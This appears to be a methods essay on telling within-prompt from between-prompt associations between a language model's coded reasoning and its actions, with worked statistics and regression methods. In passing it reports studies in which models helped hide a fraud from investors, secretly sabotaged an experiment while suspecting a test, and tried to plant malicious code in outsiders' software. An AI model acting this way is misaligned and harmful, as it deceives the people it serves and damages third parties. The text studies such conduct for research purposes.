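# Within-prompt and between-prompt associations between a language model's reasoning and its actions

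## Prompts, resampled traces and coded reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a trace, before it answers or takes an action. Safety researchers label what the traces contain and test whether the labels predict what the model does next. For example, they might test whether the model tends to refuse after a trace that mentions harm to a third party. Mentions of harm and refusals may occur together because some prompts lead to both, which is a between-prompt association. They may also occur together across repeated samples from the same prompt, which is a within-prompt association. To separate the two, researchers need repeated samples from each of many prompts and labels that a second reader could reproduce.

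### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token k in its vocabulary a score zₖ. The sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens could come next and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token then comes up 73% of the time at a temperature T of 1, 84% at 0.6 and 92% at 0.4. As T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the top token, so the model writes practically the same trace each time it receives the same prompt. Researchers often add a top-p cutoff. At a top-p of 0.95, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest.

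How much a model's traces vary on one prompt depends partly on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter chooses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used 0.6 in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, while *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used 0.4.

Small differences can grow because each sampled token becomes part of the text the model continues from. Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, using a prompt that asked for instruction in identity theft. They started new traces with opening sentences from the model's own traces and had the model finish each one 15 times. The average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 after an opening that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0.00 after "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". This is an extreme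 case, because they picked the prompt from a group for which outcomes depended heavily on the trace.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Thought Branches* that a prompt defines a distribution over traces, and that any single trace is one draw from it. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. They ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight prompts on which the answer varied. On those eight, the model answered yes 46% of the time on average, even though the prompt text did not change between runs. Someone reading only one trace per prompt would have seen a firm decision and an argument for it.

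### A table of prompts and rollouts

A scenario is the situation researchers put a model in, such as a request or a simulated job. A prompt is the exact text the model receives, so two wordings of one scenario are two prompts. A rollout is one complete sample from a prompt, including both the trace and the action. The data form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each rollout. The cell for prompt i and rollout j holds the coded feature Xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the trace has the feature and 0 if not, and the action Yᵢⱼ, which might be 1 for refusal and 0 for compliance. The table below uses invented data, with words in place of ones and zeros.

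| Prompt | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write a letter threatening a witness | mentions harm, refuses | mentions harm, refuses | no mention, refuses | mentions harm, refuses |
| B. Write a reminder to a customer who pays late | no mention, complies | no mention, complies | no mention, complies | no mention, complies |
| C. Send investors a payout figure that the lawyer has not approved | mentions harm, refuses | no mention, complies | mentions harm, complies | no mention, complies |

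Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, took 55 harmful requests from a safety test set and sampled 500 rollouts of each from Qwen3-32B, giving a table of 27,500 cells. For each cell, they recorded whether the model refused and whether it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested. They print four rollouts for one request, which asks for a document on building an explosive device. The model complies in two and refuses in two, and its remarks about testing also differ. The 55 requests are the ones that drew the most such remarks, so they are not a random sample of harmful requests.

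The number of prompts and the number of traces per prompt limit what a dataset can show. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 1,946 prompts with five traces each, which covers differences between prompts well but allows few comparisons within each prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* has the opposite design, with 50 queries and 100 samples per model in each condition.

### Coding a trace

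To fill in the feature column, researchers turn the prose of each trace into a label. They write a codebook, which lists the labels with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases, and a person or a model applies it to every trace. The examples from here on use two kinds of label, one for a value that the model cites and one for whether the model understood that an act would do harm.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) offers a typical codebook for values. The researchers read about 100 model responses to trolley problems, in which someone must choose whom to save, and listed 16 recurring rationales. They sorted these into consequentialist rationales, which judge an act by its results (such as "save more lives"), and deontological ones, which judge it by rules and duties.

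In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 16 labels for single sentences in traces where models went along with harmful requests. Their label "Risk Acknowledgement" covers a sentence that notes possible harm without settling what to do. But the choice of label can depend on what the model does next. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as "Risk Acknowledgement" if a refusal follows and as "Performative Safety" if the model goes on to help. That rule is suitable for describing how a trace moves towards harm, which is their purpose. It would invalidate a test of whether reasoning predicts action, because the coder has already used the action to choose the label, and "Risk Acknowledgement" would be associated with refusal by definition.

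Value codes can have the same flaw. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), a model judge marks each rationale as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on. Only the split between mentioned and not mentioned could serve as a predictor of the action, because the other split already depends on the action. The safest arrangement is to have one coder who sees the trace but not the action and another who sees the action but not the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues did half of this, since their refusal scorer read the prompt and the final response but not the reasoning.

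Saying that a model "understood" a harm also goes beyond what a coder can establish. A coder can tell that a trace states a harm, but this doesn't show that the statement affected the choice. A model may even act against what it has correctly stated. In three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving around a simple grid correctly reports in its trace that a wall blocks a direction, then picks that direction anyway. The inference that a model missed a harm because its trace does not mention it is weaker still, since the model may have registered the harm without writing it down.

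Few teams can read tens of thousands of traces, so most now train people to label a sample and have a model label the rest. Kakkar and colleagues had eight annotators label 691 sentences, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label all 56,931, using the definitions and some of the human-labelled examples. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) uses six models to apply a fixed codebook to conversations in which a user pushes back. Each model must supply a verbatim quotation for every label, so that a person can check it in seconds. A label stands if at least three of the six models apply it.

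### Checking agreement

If two coders cannot agree on a label, its relation to the action means little. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time whatever they read. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of items on which the two coders agree. Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

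For example, in Zhuang and Aranguri's check, a person who could not see the model coder's labels read 40 rollouts and decided whether each contained a real remark about being tested. The person and the model each found 20 such rollouts and agreed on 36 of the 40, so Pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Now suppose the label is rare, and each coder applies it to only two of the 40 rollouts, with one rollout in common. Raw agreement rises to 0.95, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.47. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents for overstepping their permissions, reports a model judge whose kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on one kind of violation and about zero on others. The paper attributes the low values largely to the rarity of those violations. Mentions of harm can be just as rare on ordinary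 requests, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the label's frequency.

A kappa also depends on how the coders worked. For *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), three annotators independently labelled 92 segments before discussing any of them. The segments came from traces that had not been used to write the codebook. Their agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders. Kakkar and colleagues report 0.74 and 0.80 for their two groups of annotators, but apparently on the same 691 sentences they had used to develop the labels, which is an easier test.

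Agreement between people suggests how well a model coder could do. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a model judged whether each of 100 traces mainly tried to solve a maths problem or concluded that it had no solution. Its kappa with each of two human readers was 0.94, compared with 0.96 between the humans. Labels for values or recognised harm leave more room for disagreement than this plain distinction does. Coders can also agree on a wrong label, and such errors distort the measured associations between reasoning and actions.

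### Missing a harm, or seeing it and going ahead

Such codes are of practical interest to people who have to decide what to do about a model that has misbehaved. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report Anthropic published in July, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed leading models in simulated jobs and searched for harmful conduct. When a model helps with something harmful, they want to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded, because the two failures need different safeguards. An instruction to check for warning signs might help a model that overlooks them, but it would probably do little for one that has already written them down.

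Their fraud scenario contains both cases. A founder closing his company asks an agent to tell investors that $180,000 remains to distribute. The files show a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure she has not approved. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, later deleted the transfer from the records at the founder's request, and never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud. In another run, it wrote that the figure would understate the payout, and refused. Gemini 3 Flash wrote "Red flag!" and sent the notices anyway.

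Lynch and colleagues consider the reasoning text alongside what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. They warn that traces may be unfaithful, meaning that they may not reflect what produced the action. The reasoning in their published transcripts is also a summary from the public interface, and a summary can omit a passing mention of harm. They still conclude that harmful compliance generally occurred when models failed to detect the harm. For GPT-5.5, this conclusion rests largely on the absence of any mention of harm, which is weak evidence, and the Gemini run is evidence against it.

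They are more cautious about counts from a different scenario, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion of being tested and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. They call this weak evidence either way. The 20 runs also shared a scenario but not a full prompt, because a second model played the user and the office software, and its messages differed from run to run.

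The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, met the same problem when it investigated a real incident. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation with several models and had another model code the unsummarised traces. Among runs in which a model went ahead with the attack, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so it is not rare for a model to recognise a harm and proceed. To tell whether mentioning harm predicts restraint, one would also need to know how often it appears in runs where the model stopped. The investigators add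 that the reasoning comes from the models under study and that they had no clear way to verify it, although they could not have understood the incident without it.

When a program can check every step of a trace, researchers can measure how far the trace departs from a sound argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic school mathematics and found that, on the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. These models are far simpler than the agents in the fraud scenario, and they may have done useful computation even when the trace was invalid. A trace also does not have to be valid to predict what a model will do. It could misdescribe how the model reached its decision and still differ reliably between runs that end in refusal and runs that do not.

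Suppose a researcher codes a large table like the invented one above and finds that traces that mention harm end in refusal more often than traces that don't. Requests like A and B could produce that result by themselves because one is plainly harmful and the other isn't. The model nearly always mentions harm and always refuses when asked for a threat to a witness, while a payment reminder gives it no reason to do either. The result could also come from repeated runs of a single request like C, where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, and the refusals fall mainly in the rollouts that mention harm.

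## How between-prompt and within-prompt associations differ

Either of these processes, or a mixture of them, can produce the same overall association between mentioning harm and refusing. A researcher who compares the refusal rate of all traces that mention harm with that of all traces that don't, ignoring which prompt each rollout came from, is measuring this pooled association. It combines a between-prompt association and a within-prompt association, and simple algebra shows how much each contributes.

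### Defining the two associations

In a table with m prompts and n rollouts per prompt, X̄ᵢ is the proportion of prompt i's traces that have the feature, and Ȳᵢ is the proportion of its rollouts that end in refusal. X̄ and Ȳ are the same proportions over the whole table.

The between-prompt association is the association between X̄ᵢ and Ȳᵢ across prompts. Each prompt is one point on a graph, and the best straight line through the points has this slope:

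between slope = Σᵢ (X̄ᵢ − X̄)(Ȳᵢ − Ȳ) / Σᵢ (X̄ᵢ − X̄)²

The within-prompt association is the association between Xᵢⱼ and Yᵢⱼ once the researcher has subtracted each prompt's own averages. A rollout then counts as high or low only in comparison with other rollouts of the same prompt:

within slope = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ)(Yᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ) / Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ)²

For a single prompt and a yes-or-no feature, the within slope is the refusal rate among traces with the feature minus the rate among traces without it. Over many prompts, it is a weighted average of these differences. Each prompt's weight is proportional to X̄ᵢ(1 − X̄ᵢ), where X̄ᵢ is the share of its traces that have the feature. This product is 0.25 when half the traces have the feature, 0.16 when 80% do, and zero when all or none do, because there is then only one group of traces.

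If the action never changes on a prompt but the feature still varies, the prompt counts towards the average with a gap of zero. Prompts where the action never changes are common in safety data. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a group of requests that drew a refusal in every sample, particularly from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, two small open models.

These quantities have other names elsewhere in statistics. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), for instance, calls between-group associations "ecological", within-group ones "conditional" and pooled ones "marginal", and includes diagrams of each.

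### How the two add up

Covariance measures how far two variables move together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other. The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = average over prompts of Cov(X, Y) within the prompt + Cov(X̄ᵢ, Ȳᵢ)

The proof takes a few lines. A rollout's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its own prompt's average plus that average's deviation from the overall mean:

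Xᵢⱼ − X̄ = (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ) + (X̄ᵢ − X̄)

The same holds for Y. Multiplying the two expressions gives four products. Two of them multiply a within-prompt deviation by a between-prompt one, and these cancel out over each prompt's rollouts because deviations from an average sum to zero. The other two give the two terms of the law.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of X gives the pooled slope, which for a yes-or-no feature is the pooled gap in refusal rates:

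pooled slope = w × between slope + (1 − w) × within slope

Here w is the share of the feature's variance that lies between prompts, which is the variance of the X̄ᵢ divided by the variance of all the Xᵢⱼ. The pooled slope therefore always lies between the other two. It is closer to the between slope when the feature depends mostly on the prompt, and closer to the within slope when the feature varies mostly across samples from the same prompt. The formula is standard, and *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (Hait, 2026) traces it to work by Mundlak in 1978.

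The weight w is larger than the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance that lies between prompts after sampling noise is removed. This is because noise in each prompt's average makes prompts look more different than they are. With n rollouts of every prompt, w = ICC + (1 − ICC)/n. Hait gives the example of an ICC of 0.05 with 10 rollouts per prompt, where w is 0.145, almost three times the ICC. With five rollouts per prompt, w would be 0.24, and with 500 it would be 0.052. A pooled analysis therefore gives more weight to the between-prompt association when there are few rollouts per prompt.

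### Three data sets

Each invented data set below has two prompts, with 100 rollouts per prompt. The feature is a mention of harm and the action is refusal.

| Data set | Prompt | Refusals among traces with the feature | Refusals among traces without it | Gap within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points |
| 1 | B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 points |
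| 2 | A | 37 of 50 (74%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | +48 points |
| 2 | B | 37 of 50 (74%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | +48 points |
| 3 | A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | −15 points |
| 3 | B | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | −15 points |

Set 1 and Set 2 have the same pooled figures: 74 refusals in 100 traces that mention harm and 26 in 100 that don't. These figures can't distinguish the two sets, but the within-prompt figures can. In Set 1, the refusal rate on each prompt is the same whether or not the trace mentions harm, while in Set 2 it differs by 48 percentage points on each prompt.

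The pooled gap in Set 1 comes from the mix of prompts. Of the 100 traces that mention harm, 80 belong to prompt A, which the model refuses 90% of the time whatever the trace contains. Most of the traces that don't mention harm belong to prompt B, which the model nearly always accepts.

The formula also gives the 48-point gap in Set 1. The feature rate is 0.8 on prompt A and 0.2 on prompt B, and the refusal rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The between slope is the difference in refusal rates divided by the difference in feature rates, 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. The feature appears in half of all traces, so its total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each prompt's feature rate is 0.3 from the overall rate of 0.5, so the variance between prompts is 0.3² = 0.09, and w is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. The pooled slope is then 0.36 × 1.33 + 0.64 × 0 = 0.48.

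| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average covariance within prompts | 0 | 0.12 | −0.024 |
| Covariance of prompt averages | 0.12 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Total covariance | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Between slope | 1.33 | undefined | 1.27 |
| Weight on the between slope (w) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Within slope | 0 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Pooled slope | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

A between-prompt slope of 1.33 means that the prompts differ in some way that the feature rate doesn't capture. A mention of harm could at most move a rollout from certain compliance to certain refusal, which would give a slope of 1. In Set 2, the prompts have identical averages, so there is no between-prompt slope and the pooled slope equals the within-prompt slope.

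In Set 3, when all prompts are pooled, traces that mention harm end in refusal 68% of the time, compared with 32% for traces that don't, a gap of +36 points. Within each prompt, however, traces that mention harm end in refusal less often, by 15 points. A model could produce this pattern if it refused some requests without discussing them and mentioned harm mainly when it was still deciding whether to comply. A safety team that relied on the pooled figure and trained the model to mention harm more often might expect more refusals, even though mentioning harm is associated with fewer refusals within every prompt.

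The pooled gap also depends on how many rollouts come from each prompt. If prompt B made up nine-tenths of the rollouts in Set 1, the gap would fall from 48 points to 22, even though the model's behavior on each prompt would be unchanged. In Set 2, the gap would stay at 48 points under any mixture. Real data are rarely as evenly balanced as these examples. Zhuang and Aranguri note that remarks about testing are unevenly spread across their 55 requests, so their pooled refusal rates reflect both within-prompt and between-prompt associations.

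### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

Social scientists met this problem long before language models, because censuses often published figures for areas rather than individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared area-level and individual-level correlations in the 1930 United States census. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946 across nine geographic divisions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203.

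His other example changes sign. Individuals born abroad were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, with a correlation of +0.118. Across the nine divisions, however, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.619. Immigrants had tended to settle in places where the native-born population was more literate. (Robinson also gave a state-level figure of −0.526, which later researchers corrected to −0.46 after finding that he had used the wrong state data.)

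Robinson's explanation also applies to prompts and rollouts. The correlation between areas depends only on each area's totals, which don't determine how the two characteristics combine in individual people. Prompt A in Set 1 has 80 traces that mention harm and 90 refusals. Between 70 and 80 of those refusals could come from traces that mention harm, so the within-prompt gap could be anywhere from −12.5 points (at 70) to +50 points (at 80). If a study publishes only each prompt's feature rate and refusal rate, readers can't tell where in that range the gap falls.

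He also showed why correlations between areas usually grow as the areas get larger, as they did when he moved from states to divisions. Similarly, a researcher who averages rollouts over broad categories of request, such as fraud or weapons, will probably find a stronger association than one who averages over individual prompts. Neither figure describes the association across repeated runs of one prompt.

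In 1958 the sociologist Hanan Selvin coined the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a relationship between groups as a relationship between individuals. Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson for a 1951 paper, is the related case in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Set 3 is an example. Set 1 has the same cause, but its trend disappears within prompts rather than reversing. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, group such cases together because accounting for another variable can reverse, shrink or strengthen an association. Here that variable is the prompt.

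*Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) uses typing to show that comparisons between people and within a person can differ. Skilled typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist will probably make more mistakes when hurrying. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that the paradox is more common than psychologists assume, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about one level, such as individuals, from data about another, such as a population. Predicting what one rollout will do from the averages of many prompts is this kind of inference.

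### Three readings of a between-prompt association

Suppose a model refuses more often on prompts where its reasoning mentions harm more often. This association has at least three possible explanations, which have different implications for whether changing the model's reasoning would change its behaviour.

One possible explanation is that the scenario causes both the reasoning and the action. A request for a letter threatening a witness may lead the model to write about harm and also, through a separate process, to refuse. Training might have taught it to refuse such requests as soon as it reads them. The mention of harm would then have no influence on the refusal, so deleting it from the trace would not change the model's action. This explanation, called scenario confounding, fits Set 1 well.

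Another reading is that the scenario affects the model's action through its reasoning. The threatening request leads the model to notice and write down a harm, and the model refuses because it has done so. On this reading, the difference still starts with the scenario, but a model that did not notice and write down the harm would refuse less often.

The remaining possibility is that the code only records what the prompt says. Many traces begin by paraphrasing the request. A paraphrase of a request to threaten a witness will contain a threat, so a coder may well mark "mentions harm" when the model has only repeated its instructions. To check this, the coder can apply the same codebook to the prompts alone. If those labels predict refusal as well as the trace averages do, coding the traces has added little.

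A trace that restates the prompt can be hard to distinguish from one that reasons about it. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a task whose prompt contains a note about a donation. A model judge scored Claude Opus 4.8's traces for awareness of being evaluated, and found clear awareness in 5.1% of the unsummarised traces and weak signs of it in 53%. The weak signs include a remark that the prompt is a manipulation attempt, which might be an inference about being tested or just a description of an odd note.

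For some features, there is direct evidence that the prompt has an influence before the reasoning starts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Aranguri, who measured at various points in a model's output how likely it was to write a sentence about being evaluated. This likelihood differed between test prompts and ordinary ones even before the model had written any reasoning. The paper concludes that the prompt is the main influence on whether such remarks appear, but a difference at the start doesn't establish how much of the variation between traces the prompt accounts for.

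### What holding the prompt fixed removes

Comparing rollouts of one prompt avoids scenario confounding, because the scenario is the same in every rollout and cannot explain why only some end in refusal. It also helps when a code only restates the prompt. The text being restated is the same each time, so the code varies only with whether the model happened to paraphrase it. If paraphrasing has no bearing on the action, the within-prompt gap will be about zero.

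A within-prompt comparison also removes the real effect that the scenario has on the action through the reasoning. Suppose the model mentions harm in 80% of traces on one prompt and 20% on another, and that on either prompt a mention raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 60%. The refusal rates will be 50% and 20%, and the entire 30-point difference comes from how often the reasoning mentions harm. A within-prompt comparison correctly measures the 50-point gap on each prompt, but it can't explain why one prompt gets more refusals than the other, because it subtracts each prompt's average first.

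In a more extreme version, every trace on one prompt mentions harm and no trace on the other does. The refusal rates are 60% and 10%, and the reasoning again accounts for the whole difference. Neither prompt has both kinds of trace, so no within-prompt comparison is possible. An analyst who looked only at within-prompt variation would drop both prompts and miss the effect.

In the version with rates of 80% and 20%, the between slope is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5, the same as the within slope. The two slopes match whenever the scenario affects refusal only through the coded feature and the feature has the same effect on every prompt. In Set 1, the between slope is 1.33 and the within slope is 0, so something else about the prompts must matter. It could be an effect that bypasses the reasoning or a part of the reasoning that nobody coded. Matching slopes don't prove that the reasoning is the cause,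 because other influences could produce a match by coincidence.

Researchers often measure an effect that runs through an intermediate step by multiplying two slopes. Here, these would be the slope from scenario to feature and the slope from feature to action. Hait shows that if the slopes are pooled, their product can fall outside the range of the between-group and within-group effects. This can happen because each pooled slope is a weighted average of a between slope and a within slope, and the two averages generally use different weights. In his example, with data on 8,363 children in 753 schools, the weights on the within slopes were 0.723 and 0.896. The resulting distortion was not distinguishable from zero, so mismatched weights do not always cause a serious error. The scenario is constant across a prompt's rollouts, so the slope from scenario to feature can only be a between-prompt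 slope, whereas a pooled slope from feature to action would also include within-prompt comparisons.

Epidemiologists have had a similar debate about areas and individuals. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief, which it links to Robinson's influence, that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than associations between areas. If everyone in a city breathes much the same air, comparing residents will not reveal how the air affects them, but comparing cities might. Similarly, all rollouts of a prompt share the same scenario, so comparing them will not reveal the scenario's effect, but comparing prompts might.

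### Which association each purpose needs

Forecasting which scenarios will go badly requires the between-prompt association. A developer with a thousand new scenarios might sample a few traces from each, count how many mention harm, and inspect the scenarios with unusual rates more closely. This would work well in Set 1, even though mentioning harm makes no difference within either prompt. The forecast can work whether the scenario drives both the reasoning and the action, affects the action through the reasoning, or is simply restated in the code. But the new prompts need to resemble the old ones, because a forecast built on an unexplained pattern can fail without warning when the kind of prompt changes.

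Researchers often take a model's certainty, meaning how strongly its next-token probabilities favour a few tokens, as a sign that its answer is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematical and scientific questions, using five models and four measures of certainty. It compared how often certainty put two questions in the right order of difficulty with how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question. Certainty was better at ordering questions for every model and every measure. For GPT-OSS-20B, its ranking of answers to the same question was close to chance. Some of the difference is to be expected, because certainty was averaged over many responses when comparing questions, which reduces noise.

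They then used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to sample for a question, and certainty near the end to decide how much each response's answer counted in a vote. Compared with always sampling 256 responses and taking a majority vote, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. The saving came from early certainty, the question-level signal, which can be used this way whether or not certainty makes a question easier.

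Identifying the bad rollouts of one task requires the within-prompt association. If a company runs the same agent on the same instructions every day, knowing that the instructions are risky on average doesn't help it tell which rollouts go wrong. It needs a feature that differs between good and bad rollouts. A mention of harm wouldn't help in Set 1, and in Set 3 it would point to the wrong rollouts.

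Zhou and colleagues give a small example of how a good overall score can hide this problem. A model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and another once out of ten. Its certainty is one for every response to the first question and zero for every response to the second. Over all 20 responses, a randomly chosen correct response has a higher certainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is 50% within either question, which is no better than chance. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about voting schemes that give more weight to confident answers. It introduces a measure called within-question discrimination, because a confidence score that differs only between questions cannot help to choose among the answers to one of them.

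Both comparisons matter for trace length because hard questions can call for long reasoning and also produce more errors. An association between length and error across questions could therefore be due to difficulty alone. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compares average length and average accuracy across questions, and separately ranks the samples for each question from shortest to longest and compares accuracy at each rank. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), shorter traces were generally more accurate even among traces for the same question, particularly on harder maths problems. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain that result.

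A monitor that applies one rule to a mix of tasks depends on the pooled association. This is reasonable as long as the mix stays the same. If the mix shifts, the monitor can perform worse even though the model has not changed, just as the gap in Set 1 shrank when prompt B supplied most of the rollouts.

Explaining an action is the most demanding use of these associations. Suppose an agent sent misleading notices in one run and refused in another run of the same prompt. A between-prompt association can't help explain the difference, because the prompt was the same both times. A within-prompt association does compare runs of the same prompt, but something else in the trace could have caused both the reasoning feature and the action. Nor is a within-prompt association enough to explain why the model behaves worse in one scenario than in another, because the scenario may have affected the action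 partly by changing how the model reasoned. To find out, an investigator would have to alter the scenario and the reasoning separately and see which change affects the action.

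## Prompt fixed effects and related regression models

Altering scenarios and traces requires new experiments, so researchers usually start by fitting a regression to rollouts they already have. The regression estimates how much the action differs, on average, for each unit of difference in the feature. With prompt fixed effects, this estimate describes only the within-prompt association. A model with a random intercept for each prompt instead mixes the within-prompt and between-prompt associations, unless the researcher also includes each prompt's average feature value as a separate term.

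### Subtracting each prompt's average

Suppose that every prompt has its own baseline αᵢ, and that the feature adds β to it:

Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The baseline covers everything about prompt i that affects all its rollouts equally, such as the scenario and the wording. The term eᵢⱼ is the variation left over. Averaging this equation over the prompt's rollouts gives Ȳᵢ = αᵢ + βX̄ᵢ + ēᵢ. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original one gives:

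Yᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ = β(Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ) + (eᵢⱼ − ēᵢ)

Statisticians call subtracting each prompt's mean from the action and the feature "demeaning". It removes the prompt's baseline, so the researcher doesn't need to know it. An ordinary regression of the adjusted action on the adjusted feature then gives the within slope defined earlier.

In Set 3 of the invented data, 80% of prompt A's traces mention harm and 88% of its rollouts end in refusal. Subtracting these rates moves a rollout that mentions harm and refuses from (1, 1) to (0.20, 0.12). On prompt B the rates are 20% and 12%, so a rollout that refuses without mentioning harm moves from (0, 1) to (−0.20, 0.88). A line fitted to all 200 adjusted points has a slope of −0.15, while a line fitted to the original points has a slope of +0.36.

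Another way to give each prompt a baseline is to add one dummy variable per prompt, which is a column that equals 1 for that prompt's rollouts and 0 for all others. The coefficient on each dummy is that prompt's αᵢ. Least squares then picks the baselines and the slope that minimise

Σᵢⱼ (Yᵢⱼ − αᵢ − βXᵢⱼ)²

Hold β at any value. The best αᵢ is the average of Yᵢⱼ − βXᵢⱼ over the prompt's rollouts, which is Ȳᵢ − βX̄ᵢ. Putting that back into the sum gives

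Σᵢⱼ [(Yᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ) − β(Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ)]²

This is the sum that the regression on demeaned data minimises, so the two methods always give the same β.

Demeaning the data by hand and then running a standard regression command can give different standard errors from a command written for fixed effects. Demeaning estimates one average per prompt, which the standard command doesn't account for, so the reported standard error will be about 3% too small with 16 rollouts per prompt and about 29% too small with two. Fixed-effects commands correct for this automatically.

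### Conditional logit for yes-or-no actions

When the action is yes or no, β in the linear regression is a difference in percentage points, which is easy to interpret. But a fixed number of points can't apply to every prompt. A mention of harm might raise the refusal rate by 25 points on a prompt that the model refuses half the time, but not on one it already refuses 90% of the time.

A logit works with odds instead. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of refusal, the odds are pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ), and the logit assumes that

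log [pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = αᵢ + βXᵢⱼ

The feature multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(β), the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 raises a refusal rate from 50% to 75%, or from 2% to about 6%.

Demeaning doesn't remove the baselines from a logit, because the equation is no longer linear in the action. Conditional logit removes them differently. It takes the number of refusals on each prompt as given and considers only which rollouts they fell in. Suppose kᵢ of prompt i's rollouts ended in refusal. The probability of the exact pattern of refusals is

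exp(αᵢkᵢ + β Σⱼ XᵢⱼYᵢⱼ) / Πⱼ [1 + exp(αᵢ + βXᵢⱼ)]

Every other pattern with kᵢ refusals has the same denominator and the same factor exp(αᵢkᵢ). Both cancel when the researcher divides by the total probability of all such patterns:

Lᵢ(β) = exp(β Σⱼ XᵢⱼYᵢⱼ) / Σ_d exp(β Σⱼ Xᵢⱼdⱼ)

The denominator sums over every way d of choosing kᵢ of the n rollouts, where dⱼ is 1 if rollout j is chosen and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β maximizes the product of these terms over all prompts.

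Prompt C in the first invented table has four rollouts. Two mention harm, and one of those two is the only rollout that ended in refusal. Any of the four could have been the refusal, so Lᵢ(β) = e^β / (2e^β + 2), which is 1/4 when β is zero.

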